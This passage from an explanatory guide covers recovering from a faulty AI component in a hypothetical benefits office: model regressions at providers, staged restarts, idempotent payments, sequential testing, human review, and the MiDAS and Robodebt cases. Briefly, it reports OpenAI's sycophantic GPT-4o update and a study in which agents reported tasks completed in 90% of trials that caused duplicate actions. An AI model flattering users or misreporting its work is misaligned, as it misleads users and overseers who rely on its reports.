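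OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began a full rollback the next day. It treated the return of GPT-4o users to a version they had already used as evidence that the problem was over. That is good evidence about the version in service, but the rollback would not have stopped the next update from having the same fault. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

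Anthropic had a harder problem that summer, because three faults overlapped. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change on 29 August, 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the model drop the most probable next token.

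An earlier workaround had been hiding the third fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, and its removal exposed a deeper bug. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The benefits office could miss an error in the same way if it tested only final payments, because a cap can hide an incorrect income figure.

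Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one. Removing the faulty calculation is stronger evidence of a fix than a fall in complaints, because the complaints had been hard to tell from ordinary variation.

A company can easily declare an error fixed too soon, as Anthropic did when it confirmed a fix on the models it knew about before finding all the models that needed it. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice saying that a bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 had been resolved. On 12 September, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added that the bug had also affected Opus 3. Ten minutes later, the company reported that it saw no ongoing issues.

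Similar problems occurred in 2026. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time, ran a wider set of tests, and found a 3% drop on one test. They withdrew the change four days after its release. Small drops are easy to miss because detecting them takes many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, a team needs about 2,900 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions get the same tasks.

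A later deployment may also undo a rollback. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI ended an outage of about 50 minutes by removing a faulty configuration. An automated deployment then restored the configuration because the system that should have blocked this had a bug. A second outage followed about an hour and a half later. The benefits office should block prompt 15 from release and check which prompt is live after the next scheduled deployment.

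### When the provider changes the model

A component can start making an error again even if nobody at the office has changed it. OpenAI's sycophantic update kept the name GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If the model's provider made a similar change during the incident window, the benefits office might also blame prompt 15 for an error that the new model caused.

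*The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, advises developers to request a dated version of a model where one exists. A name such as "chat-latest" points to whichever version OpenAI considers current. Developers should also set the other options explicitly, because defaults can change. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, and most users stayed on the new default until the company reversed it in April.

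Faults in the provider's servers can affect the office even if it uses a dated version. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 came from how it ran its models, and customers who asked for the right model could still get worse answers. The office should record the model version, prompt, document reader and settings with every test result, and treat the result as evidence only for that combination. It should rerun the incident letters whenever any of these changes, and on a regular schedule in case something has changed without notice. When the provider retires the version in use, the replacement has to pass the same tests before the office uses it on live letters.

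## Restarting the automation in stages

Tests on saved letters can't show everything that will happen when the component works on live cases again, so the hypothetical benefits office should bring it back gradually. The office should meet six conditions before letting the component write to any live record.

| Condition | What would meet it in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| A tested cause | Prompt 15 fails on the incident letters, and prompt 16 passes, including on the 400 that engineers set aside |
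| Records that are right to a stated bound | Staff have read the letters behind the corrected records a second time, and the residual error bound for the other 10,500 is about 1% |
| A fence around uncertain records | The case system refuses the component's changes to them |
| No unsettled in-flight actions | Someone knows the outcome of every payment, letter and update that was under way at the stop |
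| A tested way to stop again | A timed drill has worked |
| A named person who accepts what remains | That person has signed a list of the known gaps, with figures |

The limits on what the component can do should be set in the case system's permissions, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Letters go to staff if the claimant's record is suspected or confirmed to be wrong, or if its status can't be determined. For the thousands of records whose status is still unknown, the component can draft an income figure from a new letter, but a person has to approve it.

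A new letter can also hide an old error. Suppose nobody had checked case 4417 and the claimant wrote on day 40 to report a pay rise to 1,400 a month. The component would read the letter correctly and record the right current income. But the record would still show 600 for the previous 39 days, for which the office would have overpaid the claimant. The ledger should keep the earlier period marked "unknown" even after the component records the new income.

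In the drill, someone stops the component without warning, and engineers measure how long it keeps writing. They also check that it stays off after the next scheduled deployment, because an automated deployment restored OpenAI's faulty configuration in July.

### Payments and updates with an unknown outcome

An in-flight action is one that software has started but whose outcome nobody yet knows. Suppose the office's software sent a payment order to the bank just before the stop, and the connection dropped before the bank replied. There are three possibilities:

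| What happened | What the bank's records show a minute later | Result of sending the order again |
|---|---|---|
| The order never reached the bank | No payment | One payment, as intended |
| The bank paid, but its reply got lost | One payment | Two payments |
| The order is still on its way | No payment | Two payments, once the first order arrives |

The office should therefore ask the bank whether it has received the order before sending it again. This prevents a double payment if the bank's reply was lost, but not if the order is delayed, because the bank's records look the same for a delayed order as for a lost one until the delayed order arrives.

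*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents recover from lost replies. Each task was run twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the faulty run, a simulated service carried out a change, such as renewing a subscription, but the agent received a connection error. Pairing the runs separates failures to recover from failures to do the task at all. Across 2,880 pairs, agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time.

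In a third of the pairs, the software repeated any failed call up to three times, and 53.3% of these trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. In another third, it attached an idempotency key to every call. The three services that honoured the keys had no duplicates, but six of the other nine had no protection against repeated requests, so the overall duplicate rate was still 45.4%.

Sah and colleagues ran the main study on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and repeated it with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The commercial models recovered only about 21% of the time with simple retries. When the researchers made all 12 services honour keys, the commercial models recovered 97.2% of the time and caused no duplicates. The study covers only 12 tasks, with one fault in each run, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

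Recovery also depended on when the connection failed. Retrying was safe if the service had not yet changed anything. If the service was partway through a change, simple retries and keys worked in none of the four tasks that the researchers could test this way, and checking the service's state before retrying worked in one. The benefits office has a similar problem in any case where the component had written a new income but not yet recalculated the entitlement. A caseworker should open each of these cases and finish or reverse the update.

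Stronger models do much better if they can decide for themselves whether to retry. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told nine models to carry out each action on simulated services exactly once. When a reply was lost, the six strongest, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked whether the action had gone through, and they caused duplicates in only 0.5% of trials. When the original request was late, they caused duplicates in 56% of trials, typically because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. Across all nine models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials that produced a duplicate.

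Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve late requests. Until a late request takes effect, an agent sees what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that always retries lost requests will therefore also retry a late one if the delay is long enough. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of trials. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Offering keys on every service cut duplicates from 28% to 4% without any waiting. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

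Ordinary code should therefore create the key from facts such as the case number, the payment month and the purpose of the payment, and save it before the first attempt. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat payments that have already gone through, so the saved key also matters after a rollback. A later correction to the same month's payment needs a different key, or the bank may treat it as a repeat.

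Keys can also expire. According to Stripe's payment guide *Advanced error handling*, the older version of the company's interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours. During that time, a developer who gets no reply should retry with the same key and details. After that, the developer should stop retrying and find out what happened, because either the old key or a new one could start a second payment. Even an explicit server error doesn't prove that the payment failed. If the benefits office's bank had similar rules, most keys from the 12-day incident window would have expired, and staff would have to check the bank's records to find out whether each unresolved payment went through.

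### Four stages

Software teams often begin with a canary release, which gives a new version to a small share of users first. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests starting more cautiously with agents that can modify records, by running them in "shadow mode", where their output has no effect, or by requiring approval for each action. The benefits office could do both before it restarts the automation for a small share of cases.

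| Stage | What the component does | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Reads every letter and saves its answers to a holding file, while staff enter the incomes | It passes the error test, both overall and for pay that isn't monthly | It fails either test or changes a live record |
| Drafts with approval | Proposes an income for a person to approve or correct | It passes again, and reviewers catch at least eight in ten planted errors | It fails the test |
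| Small share | Writes incomes from 50 random letters a day without approval, and staff check all 50 the same day | It passes again, and the records have been through a full payment run | It fails the test or causes a wrong payment |
| Full volume | Writes all incomes outside the fence, and staff check a random 50 a day | Checks continue | It fails the test, which starts afresh each month |

Each stage also needs a named person with the authority to stop it. If engineers edit prompt 16 during the small-share stage, the edited prompt goes back to shadow running. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* likewise treats any version changed during a canary release as a new candidate, unless the team has separately justified another procedure.

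Shadow running adds little work, because staff are already entering the incomes by hand. Staff must not see the component's answers, and ordinary software can compare the two sets. If staff get 2% of incomes wrong, their mistakes alone will cause about 20 differences in the 1,000 comparisons made each day. A third person should settle every difference. Otherwise, the office would record staff mistakes as the component's, and even a component that made no mistakes would probably fail.

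Shadow running can't reveal problems in the programs that use the incomes, and some of these problems take time to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a software release whose fault made devices run out of memory, which may crash some devices within minutes of starting the new version and others only after hours. In the benefits office, a fault may not appear until the monthly payment run, so the small-share stage should last at least until then, even if the component passes the error test in four days.

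The letters may also change between stages. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that it is harder to compare a new model with an old one while the incoming cases are changing. If many employers change their pay in April, for example, the April letters may be harder to read than the March ones. The office should therefore compare the component with the staff on letters from the same days.

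### When to end a stage

A sequential test usually requires staff to check fewer letters at each stage than a fixed sample does. They look at the result after every letter and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Wald (1945) set out the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and *AgentAssay* applies it to AI agents. In one of its examples, distinguishing a success rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 109 runs with a fixed sample. With a sequential test, it takes an average of about 52 runs if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%.

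The benefits office first chooses two error rates. It would accept a component that misreads 0.5% of letters, but not one that misreads 2%, which is no better than its staff. The break-even rule would allow up to 8.7%, but it compares only costs. The office also accepts a 5% risk of stopping a component whose error rate is 0.5%, and a 5% risk of passing one whose error rate is 2%.

The test keeps a score that compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. It starts at 1. An error is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, so each error multiplies the score by 4. A correct answer is slightly less likely at 2%, so each one multiplies the score by 98 ÷ 99.5, or about 0.985:

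score = 4^(errors) × 0.985^(correct answers)

The component fails if the score reaches 19 (95 ÷ 5), and passes if it falls to 1/19.

| Errors so far | Correct answers needed to pass | When the latest error stops the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | |
| 1 | 286 | Never |
| 2 | 377 | Never |
| 3 | 468 | If it comes within the first 82 letters |
| 4 | 559 | If it comes within the first 175 letters |

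The component passes a stage after 194 correct answers in a row, and each error adds about 91 to the number required. Two errors can't stop the stage, because they raise the score to 16 at most, but a third within roughly the first 80 letters will. One early error is no reason for alarm, because even a component with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 38% chance of reading the first 194 letters without a mistake. At that error rate, the test takes about 330 letters on average, whereas a fixed sample with the same risks would need more than 500.

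The test is much less decisive when the true error rate is between the two rates. A component that misreads about 1.1% of letters is roughly as likely to pass as to fail. An office that can't tolerate that risk should set the unacceptable rate lower and expect to check more letters.

The calculation assumes that results are independent and that every letter has the same chance of an error. Letters from people who work for the same employer may use the same wording, so the component may read all of them correctly or all of them wrongly. A mixed sample can also include too few of the letters most at risk. If one letter in five is about pay that isn't monthly, a sample of 194 will include only about 39 of them. Even if the component reads all 39 correctly, it could still misread up to 7% of such letters. The office should therefore test them separately. This would take about four weeks at the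 small-share stage, which has ten such letters a day, but only a day in shadow running, which has 200.

The test also assumes that staff recognise every error. If they notice only half, a 2% error rate looks like 1%, and the component's chance of passing rises from 5% to roughly 60%. Repeating a failed test also makes a pass more likely. With three attempts, a component with a 2% error rate has up to a 14% chance of passing at least once.

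### Clearing the backlog

Suppose the component writes nothing for 15 working days, and staff process 700 of the 1,000 letters that arrive each day. When it restarts, 4,500 letters are waiting. The holding file already contains the component's answers for them, so the office could load all the answers in one night. But some of them come from prompt 15, and if 2% of the 4,500 answers were wrong, the office would add 90 wrong incomes before anyone had checked them.

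The backlog should have its own queue, which the component starts on only after passing the small-share stage. Until then, staff can handle urgent letters by hand. It is reasonable to order claimants by their next payment date, but the component should process each claimant's letters in the order they were written. For example, a claimant may have written in the first week that their income had fallen to 900, and in the third week that it was back to 1,300. If the component processes the later letter first and each new income replaces the last, the record will end up at 900.

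The office also has to limit how many old letters the component processes each day. At 300 a day, it would clear the backlog in 15 working days, and staff could check a random sample each evening before the next batch. The limit also protects the case system and the programs that use it, which thousands of simultaneous requests may overload. Retrying all the failed requests at the same moment makes the overload worse. AWS recommends increasing the wait after each failure, adding a random delay, and capping the total number of retries.

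Before the software records an income, it should check whether someone has already dealt with the letter. A caseworker may have entered the income during a phone call, or the post room may have scanned the letter twice. A file fingerprint won't identify a second scan because the two image files differ. The software therefore also needs to compare the case number, the date on the letter and the income.

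Scheduled jobs can cause duplicates too. Some scheduling programs run every missed run of a job as soon as someone switches it back on. If the office had paused its nightly copy to the housing department for 15 days, that department could receive 15 copies at once. Catching up on missed payment runs would be much worse, so staff should cancel the missed runs before switching a job back on.

### What human approval is worth

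The draft stage depends on people noticing wrong incomes, which is hard when most drafts are right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

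Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed (79%).

Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that couldn't expose the fault. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks. In 23, these extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. The supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

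People who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. Skilled programmers found more defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, but the one-in-11 result comes from six people.

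Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any remedies, and approving incomes is simpler than reviewing code, but their results still suggest some precautions for the benefits office. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer would see about one wrong draft in every 200. The office could plant an error in one of every 20 drafts so that reviewers see mistakes more often, and tell them each day which planted errors they missed. The software must remove the planted errors before anything reaches a case record.

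The reviewer should fill in the pay details from the original letter before seeing the draft, as in the second reading of corrected records. This takes almost as long as doing the work by hand, so the draft stage is useful mainly as a short test. If the audit trail shows that reviewers usually approve a draft in four seconds, they probably aren't reading the letters.

The component's own explanation should not replace the letter. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as reviewers of code written by coding agents. Evidence that was organised but unchecked led the reviewers to catch more defects, but also to reject more good work. When given results from the official tests, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected less good work. People may respond differently.

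The person who approves the restart needs more than a summary that looks complete. They should have:

- the test results, with the versions tested and every failed attempt
- the number of records with each status, and the residual error bound
- every payment whose outcome is still unknown
- a few random letters beside the component's answers, chosen by someone outside the repair team

Whoever signs accepts these specific gaps until a stated date. The signer should be someone who did not lead the repair, and an outside auditor should be able to see the same evidence. Otherwise the office would be judging its own work, as the Australian department did.

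### Restarting too early or too late

Restarting too late and restarting too early both cost money. Suppose the component is ready, with an error rate of 0.5%, but the office still processes every letter by hand. With the costs in the break-even rule and £60 an error, each day of waiting wastes £4,900. If the office instead restarts at full volume while the component still misreads 10% of letters, it loses £800 a day compared with manual work. At £400 an error, restarting too early is the more expensive mistake, losing £28,000 a day compared with £10,000 for waiting.

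Restarting in stages reduces the cost of doing so too early. At 50 letters a day, the £28,000 falls to £1,400, and the component adds about five wrong incomes a day instead of 100. Staff check all 50 letters the same day, so they can correct most of the errors before the next payment run.

The harm from delaying the restart can be harder to notice. Claimants wait longer for decisions as letters pile up, and tired or temporary staff may exceed the 2% error rate the office assumed. The office may also keep adding tests because nobody wants to be responsible for another error.

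The benefits office should therefore set a date to review what is holding up the restart. If the component still fails the test for pay that isn't monthly, the office can leave those letters with staff and restart automation for the rest, provided it can reliably tell the two groups apart.

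## Informing those who relied on the wrong records, and closing the incident

The hypothetical benefits office changed the income in case 4417 from 600 to 1,300 in only one database entry. The housing department's copy, the decision letter, any hardship supplement and the overpayment stay unchanged until somebody deals with each one.

The next nightly copy may not help much. If it sends only current incomes, the housing department will learn that the claimant earns 1,300 now, but not that the 600 was wrong from the start. It will have no reason to review the decisions it made while the record was wrong.

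### Sending the correction and reopening decisions

By now the office has corrected 1,293 incomes, the 1,203 it found first and another 90 that came to light when staff compared the unflagged records with employers' wage reports. The lineage shows who or what received each wrong figure. For case 4417, the list might look like this:

| Recipient | What the office sends | What counts as confirmation |
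|---|---|---|
| Housing department | The wrong and right incomes, with dates | The income that its own system now holds, and a list of decisions it has reopened |
| Claimant | A corrected letter explaining the error and its effect on payments | A reply or a phone call; a returned envelope means someone must try again |
| Caseworker who granted the supplement | The case, marked for review | A recorded decision with reasons |
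| Payment system | The recalculated entitlement | The amount of the next payment |

The correction needs to include the date from which each income figure applies. Without that date, a late correction could overwrite a pay rise the claimant has since reported.

A message that the housing department has received the file doesn't show that anyone applied it. A better check is to ask the department to export the incomes it now holds for all 1,293 cases, so that ordinary software can compare them with the corrected ones. If 1,270 match, staff have 23 to follow up. The department may have a good reason for some of these differences, such as a more recent payslip.

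The benefits office can't change the housing department's decisions, so it has to ask the department to reopen them and to send the correction to anyone the department passed the wrong income to. The office's own caseworkers should begin by reviewing decisions that took something away from a claimant. Their review should include decisions that a tribunal has upheld, because the tribunal may have relied on the same wrong income.

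### Who bears the cost

All 1,293 claimants had too low an income on record, so the office overpaid most of them. If the average overpayment was £210, writing it all off would cost £271,530 of public money. Recovering it would mean taking money from people with low incomes who reported their pay correctly and have probably spent the overpayment. If the law allows, the office should generally write off an overpayment that the claimant had no reasonable way to notice. A write-off is harder to justify for someone whose payment suddenly tripled, but even then the office should explain its calculation and agree instalments before it collects anything. It should also coordinate with the housing department, or the claimant may get two demands in the same month.

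The recovery itself may have left some people underpaid. For example, a claimant's monthly income may have fallen from £1,300 to £900 during the incident window, while the provisional payment still assumed £1,300. At 30p in the pound, that claimant is underpaid by £120 a month. Others may have lost money because staff mistook four-weekly pay for fortnightly pay when correcting a record. The office should pay these people what they are owed at once, without making them apply, and cover any bank charges the shortfall caused.

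### Legal duties to tell others

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. The UK version of Article 19, *Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data* (2016), requires an organisation to communicate the correction to every recipient of the data, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". The organisation must also tell the person who the recipients are if they ask.

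Sending one file to a housing department is clearly not disproportionate. The GDPR separately requires an office to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, which applies when it corrects its own error even if it argues that Article 19 covers only requested corrections. Article 19 doesn't require the office to confirm that recipients applied the correction, so the office could comply and still leave the 600 in use.

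The EU AI Act's *Article 73* also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority once it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The provider must generally report no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can file an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is another reason to save prompt 15 before replacing it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider.

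A wrong income figure counts as a serious incident only if the malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a list of harms, including death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined. A small overpayment probably falls outside the definition, but an office that wrongly stopped someone's only income would find it harder to argue that its error was not a serious incident.

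The European Commission consulted on draft guidance on serious incidents and a reporting template until 7 November 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, the original start date for Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties for public benefits until December 2027, so a provider should take legal advice on whether it must already report.

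### Michigan's MiDAS

Two government systems show how long it can take to repair downstream effects. Both made decisions automatically using fixed rules rather than machine learning.

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. Bridge Michigan reported that the system automatically accused tens of thousands of people of taking improper payments. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked its conclusions, and that it had compounded the error by automatically imposing large fines.

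Claimants sued in 2015. The State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023) defines the affected group as people whom the automated process wrongly found to have committed fraud over benefits they received between 1 October 2013 and 31 August 2015, and from whom the state then wrongly collected money.

The state first reimbursed people for lost benefits, and many of them spent this money on legal fees for their appeals (University of Michigan, 2024). A further $20 million settlement covered harm resulting from the accusations and the loss of benefits. *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2024) reports that the state announced the settlement in October 2022 and the court gave final approval on 29 January 2024. The approval came more than eight years after the period the settlement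 covered.

The claimants' lawyers reported in Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people could share the money. That averages less than $6,700 each before legal fees. The settlement left out many of the people MiDAS had accused. Michigan Public (2022) reported that it covered only those who first had money taken on or after a cut-off date, and claim forms were due by 14 April 2023.

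### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also miscalculated people's incomes by confusing pay periods. It took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If they had claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income, they would seem to have been overpaid.

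Murphy (2021) approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

In November 2019, the Australian government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, but Services Australia still had to find the ones it had already raised. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), the agency's system had no marker for averaged debts, so staff had to examine each debt by hand. They started with debts where at least 90% of the fortnightly earnings were consecutive identical amounts, a likely sign of averaging.

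In February 2020, the agency widened the search to earlier debts and others that the first search had missed, and found more than 97,000 additional averaged debts. Its total rose from about 470,000 in May to 525,648 in August. The agency estimated that it might still have missed 2,000 to 6,000, and by October it had found 113 of these. The accounting firm KPMG considered the search reasonable given the technology and data, but noted that the agency had accepted a "high residual risk" of missing some debts. Staff recorded a category for each debt but did not have to record their evidence, which made their decisions harder to review.

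The invalid debts also continued to affect people during the search. The agency kept collecting each debt until someone had categorised it, because its system couldn't freeze one type of debt separately. Freezing a debt didn't stop payments that people had set up through their banks, and in September 2020 the agency identified 5,833 people who had kept paying averaged debts this way. Others couldn't get an advance on their benefits because the invalid debt was still on their record.

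Refunds began on 27 July 2020, eight months after the scheme stopped. Murphy reports that the government had repaid A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had collected, by the time of the first settlement. Former claimants who were owed money had to confirm their bank details first. The agency initially refused refunds to about 1,400 people whose debts a tribunal had upheld. It also had no plan to write to those it judged ineligible, although it had earlier advised people to wait for contact. Manthorpe recommended writing to them and explaining how to ask for a review.

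Compensation took much longer. In September 2022, people received payments similar to interest from a A$112 million settlement, which also covered legal costs. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing, mainly because the agency had calculated their final debts from payslips and similar evidence. After a public inquiry revealed new documents, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved this in June 2026, and *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) gives the reasons.

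This time people had to register, and only about 34.4% did. Beach thought some had probably not registered because they struggle to deal with bureaucracy, but he did not consider the rate "troublingly low". Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Payments based on individual losses should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

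An agency can also know roughly whom it owes and still fail to pay them. In a separate exercise, Services Australia had refunded only 338 of about 44,000 people who had overpaid their debts, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*. About 2,700 had died before anyone identified the problem.

### The closing file

The benefits office should close its incident with a file that an outsider could check, centred on the final count. While comparing records with wage reports, staff read another 800 letters and found 90 wrong incomes, 700 right ones and 10 they could not settle. Their final random sample of 300 added 270 cleared records, because they had already read the letters for the other 30.

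| Final status | Records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1,293 | Two people have read the letter separately, and the stored income agrees |
| Cleared | 1,567 | A person has read the letter, and the income was right all along |
| Undeterminable | 10 | The letter is unclear, and no other source settles the matter |
| Unknown | 9,130 | Nobody has read the letter, but the income roughly agrees with the employer's report |
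| Suspected, confirmed wrong or corrected | 0 | |

Along with the count, the file should give the upper bound on the number of errors remaining. Here that is about 104 incomes at 95% confidence, or about 116 if readers notice only nine errors in ten.

Each of the 10 undeterminable records needs a provisional income, the approver's name and a review date. The office might accept the claimant's own account, or use whichever plausible income gives the higher payment and promise not to recover the difference. A general rule is quicker if there are many such records. After another Australian error in calculating benefits, the government raised the limit for waiving small debts to A$250. National Legal Aid expected this to cover 1.2 million debts in 2025–26. People with larger affected debts could apply for up to A$600. Such a rule spares people a long investigation, but a fixed sum may be well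 below what someone lost.

Every claim in the file should point to its evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The component no longer makes the error | Results on the 400 letters set aside and from each stage of the restart, including failures |
| The corrected incomes are right | Both readings of each letter, and the value read back from the database |
| Few other incomes are wrong | The sampling plan, all 300 results, and the readers' scores on planted errors |
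| Recipients have applied the corrections | Their exported data, with any differences explained |
| Claimants have received what the office owes them | Payment records, and a list of people whom staff could not reach |

The file also needs a date for an effectiveness check, a later test that the fix has held. Three months after the return to full volume would be reasonable, since the component will have processed three months of letters and payments by then. Someone outside the repair team should check 149 randomly chosen new letters about pay that isn't monthly. If the component read them all correctly, the office can be 95% confident that it misreads no more than 2% of such letters.

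The checker should also look up 60 of the corrected incomes in both the case system and the housing department's copy, because an old backup or a delayed import may have restored the wrong figures. If the check fails, the office should reopen the original incident to keep the new evidence with the old.

### Closing with unknowns left

The office may be justified in closing the incident with 9,130 records still unknown, though some people would say it has no right to. Reading the remaining letters would cost £36,520. The office had expected about 102 errors among the unread records and has since found 90, so perhaps 12 remain, and each would cost about £3,000 to find. Even if 104 remain, each would cost about £350. The same staff could probably help more people by reaching those who haven't replied or by dealing with new claims. Waiting for certainty can also hurt people whose cases are already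 clear. If Services Australia had held back every refund until it had found the last averaged debt, hundreds of thousands of people would have waited longer.

But the people whose records are still wrong had no say in that calculation. Closing an incident usually ends its budget and moves its staff to other work, and managers who read "closed" may assume that every record is right. Evidence also disappears as logs expire, letters go missing and claimants die. Services Australia found the additional 97,000 debts only because it kept widening the search.

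Outsiders may not learn about a problem unless someone tells them. The agencies knew about the other Australian calculation error in October 2020, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman first heard of it in February 2023, according to the Ombudsman's *Services Australia and the Department of Social Services*.

The benefits office can reasonably close the incident if it keeps the means to reopen it. It should keep the letters and logs, leave the "unknown" warnings in the case system, send the file to an outside auditor, and accept later claims without a deadline. It could also write to all 9,130 claimants, state the income it holds for each and ask them to report any mistake. At £1 a letter, this would cost about a quarter as much as reading the originals. The office should not treat silence as confirmation, because many people won't reply and those it has overpaid have a reason not to.

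The case for closing is much weaker if the office can't set an upper limit on how many errors remain, for example because it has lost the letters and has no other source to sample. It is also weaker if a single remaining error could lead to someone losing their home. The office should then keep the incident open at least until staff have checked everyone who faces that risk.
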